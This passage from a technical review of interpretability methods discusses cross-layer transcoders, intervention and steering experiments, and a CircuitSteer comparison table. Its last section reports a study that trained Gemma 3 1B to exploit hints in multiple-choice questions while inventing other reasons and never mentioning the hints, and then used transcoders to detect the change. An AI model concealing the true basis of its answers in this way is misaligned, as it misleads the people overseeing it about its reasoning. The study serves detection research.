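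An addition problem shows such a knock-on effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the latents for a final digit of 6, the latents for the sum's final digit weakened, those for its approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as it would if it added 9 to itself in the last digit. Reversing the latents for 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiment supports separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size better than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic.

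These experiments often need strong interventions. Multiplying the single latent that promotes "A" as the second letter of "DAG" by −1 had little effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a larger effect. The researchers also usually changed groups of related latents and, in the acronym case, reported the range with the largest effect. The case studies are therefore a coarse test of graphs that predict the effect of each latent at each layer.

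### How well the predictions held up

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts and removed each latent in turn, using constrained patching over the layer it reads from and the next two layers. They compared the graph's estimate of each latent's influence on later latents with the measured change in those later latents' activations. The Spearman (rank) correlation between the two was 0.72. Few pairs of latents had a large estimated influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

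The graphs are useful for deciding which connections to investigate, but the correlation of 0.72 overstates how well they predict indirect effects, because it also includes direct effects that were almost certain to appear. It also uses absolute changes, so it doesn't test whether one latent excites or inhibits another.

A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model for the same prompt, then compare the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of this error comes from differences in direction rather than size, because when two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, even the best rescaling of one leaves a squared error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ relative to the other.

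The errors compound over further layers. The direction gets worse gradually, while the size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that missing normalisation is the cause, since the local replacement model can't rescale its vectors when they grow. Larger dictionaries reconstruct ordinary activations better, but they had worse errors in size and slightly worse directions, so a CLT with low reconstruction error won't necessarily predict an intervention well.

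They ran the same test on PLTs, which makes it the most direct comparison of the two designs under intervention. The cosines were broadly similar. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer later, but errors in the largest PLTs then built up slightly faster, perhaps because the CLT's paths are shorter. The similar cosines are some evidence against the view that CLTs skip far more steps than PLTs. A CLT that skips a step can't respond when that step's input changes, so widespread shortcuts like the one in the XOR network should have lowered its cosines. However, an average could hide such shortcuts on particular prompts.

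### What a successful intervention establishes

If switching off a CLT latent changes the output as predicted, its decoder vectors together contain something the model uses, but they may not represent a single feature. In case (c), where "Eiffel" at layer 1 causes "Paris" at layer 2, one latent can write the directions for both features. Constrained patching over both layers removes both directions and changes the answer as expected, but it would do the same if the two directions represented the same feature.

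A shorter range is more informative. In the four-layer example, suppose the researcher removes the latent's contribution only at layers 1 and 2. If the later MLPs depend on the earlier ones, they have nothing to amplify and the final strength is 0. If they work in parallel, they still write 0.75 and 1.125, so the final strength is 1.875. The result therefore shows whether the later contributions depend on the earlier ones, and a CLT that merges dependent steps will predict it incorrectly. Like the cut-link test, this test can't distinguish amplification from the computation of a new feature.

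While working on *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues expected cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to make steering easier because each feature appears only once, but they often found it harder. They report this as an impression, without measurements, and acknowledge that it doesn't prove that CLTs are unfaithful. Double counting could also make steering harder, as could a range of layers that blocks the feature's usual effects.

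Steering may also depend on which latents are chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each latent an input score and an output score. In Gemma 2 models, latents with high output scores steered text generation well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the topic. Early layers contain many latents that respond to particular input words, and CLTs tend to concentrate activity in those layers, so a typical CLT latent might be harder to steer with. However, the experiments covered only single latents from residual-stream SAEs, and a CLT latent that reads from an early layer can still write directly to late layers.

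### Steering along matched latents

With separate dictionaries, a researcher can steer several matched latents at once. Laptev and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, using the flow graphs they had built from cosine similarities between decoder vectors. To suppress the topic of physics, they started with ten latents, extended the set along the graphs, and asked the model to continue a sentence about problems in theoretical physics. GPT-4o-mini scored how much physics remained and how coherent the text was.

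Steering at all layers up to a chosen one worked better than steering at that layer alone, and both worked better than using only the original ten latents. The larger sets also made the result less sensitive to the rescaling factor. Laptev and colleagues suggest that several small changes disturb the model less than one large change. Removing the topic early may also let later layers recover ordinary language.

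Promoting a topic was less successful than removing one. For themes such as weddings and religion, steering at many layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. The difference may come from double counting. If steering at an earlier layer has already removed the feature from the stream, the matched latent in a later SAE is inactive and there is nothing left to subtract. Promotion adds a fixed amount at every layer, regardless of earlier additions. Laptev and colleagues partly allowed for this by reducing the strength with depth. One schedule multiplied it by $e^{-0.05\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, which leaves 61% at layer 10 and 37% at layer 20.

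Steering with matched latents can also introduce unwanted meanings. Earlier work found that strongly steering a layer 12 latent for London produced text about fashion and exhibitions. The flow graph for this latent leads back to fashion-related latents in earlier layers, which may explain the side effect. Steering along the whole chain would add those earlier directions too. The tests used one prompt for suppression and another for promotion, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

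*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on more tasks. The method connects latents in different layers only if both are active on the same input and their decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity. It keeps connections more common in examples of the behaviour than in contrasting ones, averages the selected decoder vectors at each layer, and adds the averages while the model runs.

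The table compares this with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts, and with inference-time intervention (ITI), which uses linear probes on attention heads. Higher values mean a larger reduction in the behaviour. A dash means no setting reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 while keeping normalised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, at 1.5 or below.

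| Model and behaviour | CAA, one layer | CAA, several layers | ITI | CircuitSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxic continuations | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxic comments | – | – | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2 2B, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.230 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy | – | – | – | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxic continuations | 0.090 | 0.114 | – | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
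| Llama 3.1 8B, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 | – | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | – | – | 0.356 | 0.156 |

In four of the five cases where both versions of CAA worked, steering several layers did better than steering one, so some of the benefit of using several layers doesn't require a dictionary. CircuitSteer was the only method that worked in all eight cases. But ITI had a larger effect than CircuitSteer in four of the five cases where ITI worked, and each evaluation used only 100 prompts.

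Without the cosine requirement, the text became much less fluent on the hardest behaviours. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to directions that interfere across layers, though latents that merely fire together may also be worse matches. But the requirement excludes features whose directions change more between layers. In Gemma the SAEs were six layers apart, so a high cosine selects features whose directions barely changed over that distance, which are the features a single shared dictionary would handle best.

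### Detecting what training changed

Multi-layer dictionaries can also serve as detectors. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The trained model scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hints. Singhal and Kumar then applied the Gemma Scope 2 CLTs, which McDougall and colleagues had trained on the original model, to the newly trained one and looked for places where reconstruction got worse.

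The errors were concentrated at layers 20 to 23. Two CLT latents were active on every prompt tested but never in the original model. However, the CLTs couldn't distinguish hint use from harmless changes in answer format, because the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change.

Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of errors with correct hints correlated at 0.971 with the pattern for wrong hints, and concluded that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever they contain. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because if both patterns share a component ten times as large as their independent parts, they will correlate at $100/101$, or 0.99, even if the parts due to the hints have nothing in common.

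The study didn't test PLTs or single-layer SAEs, so it can't show whether the cross-layer design helped. McDougall and colleagues evaluated the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on reconstruction, interpretability and graph size but not on steering, and they list comparing SAE steering with ordinary steering vectors as an open problem. A fair test would steer the same behaviour in the same model with each of a CLT, matched single-layer latents and a shared dictionary, then compare the side effects when each changes the behaviour by the same amount.
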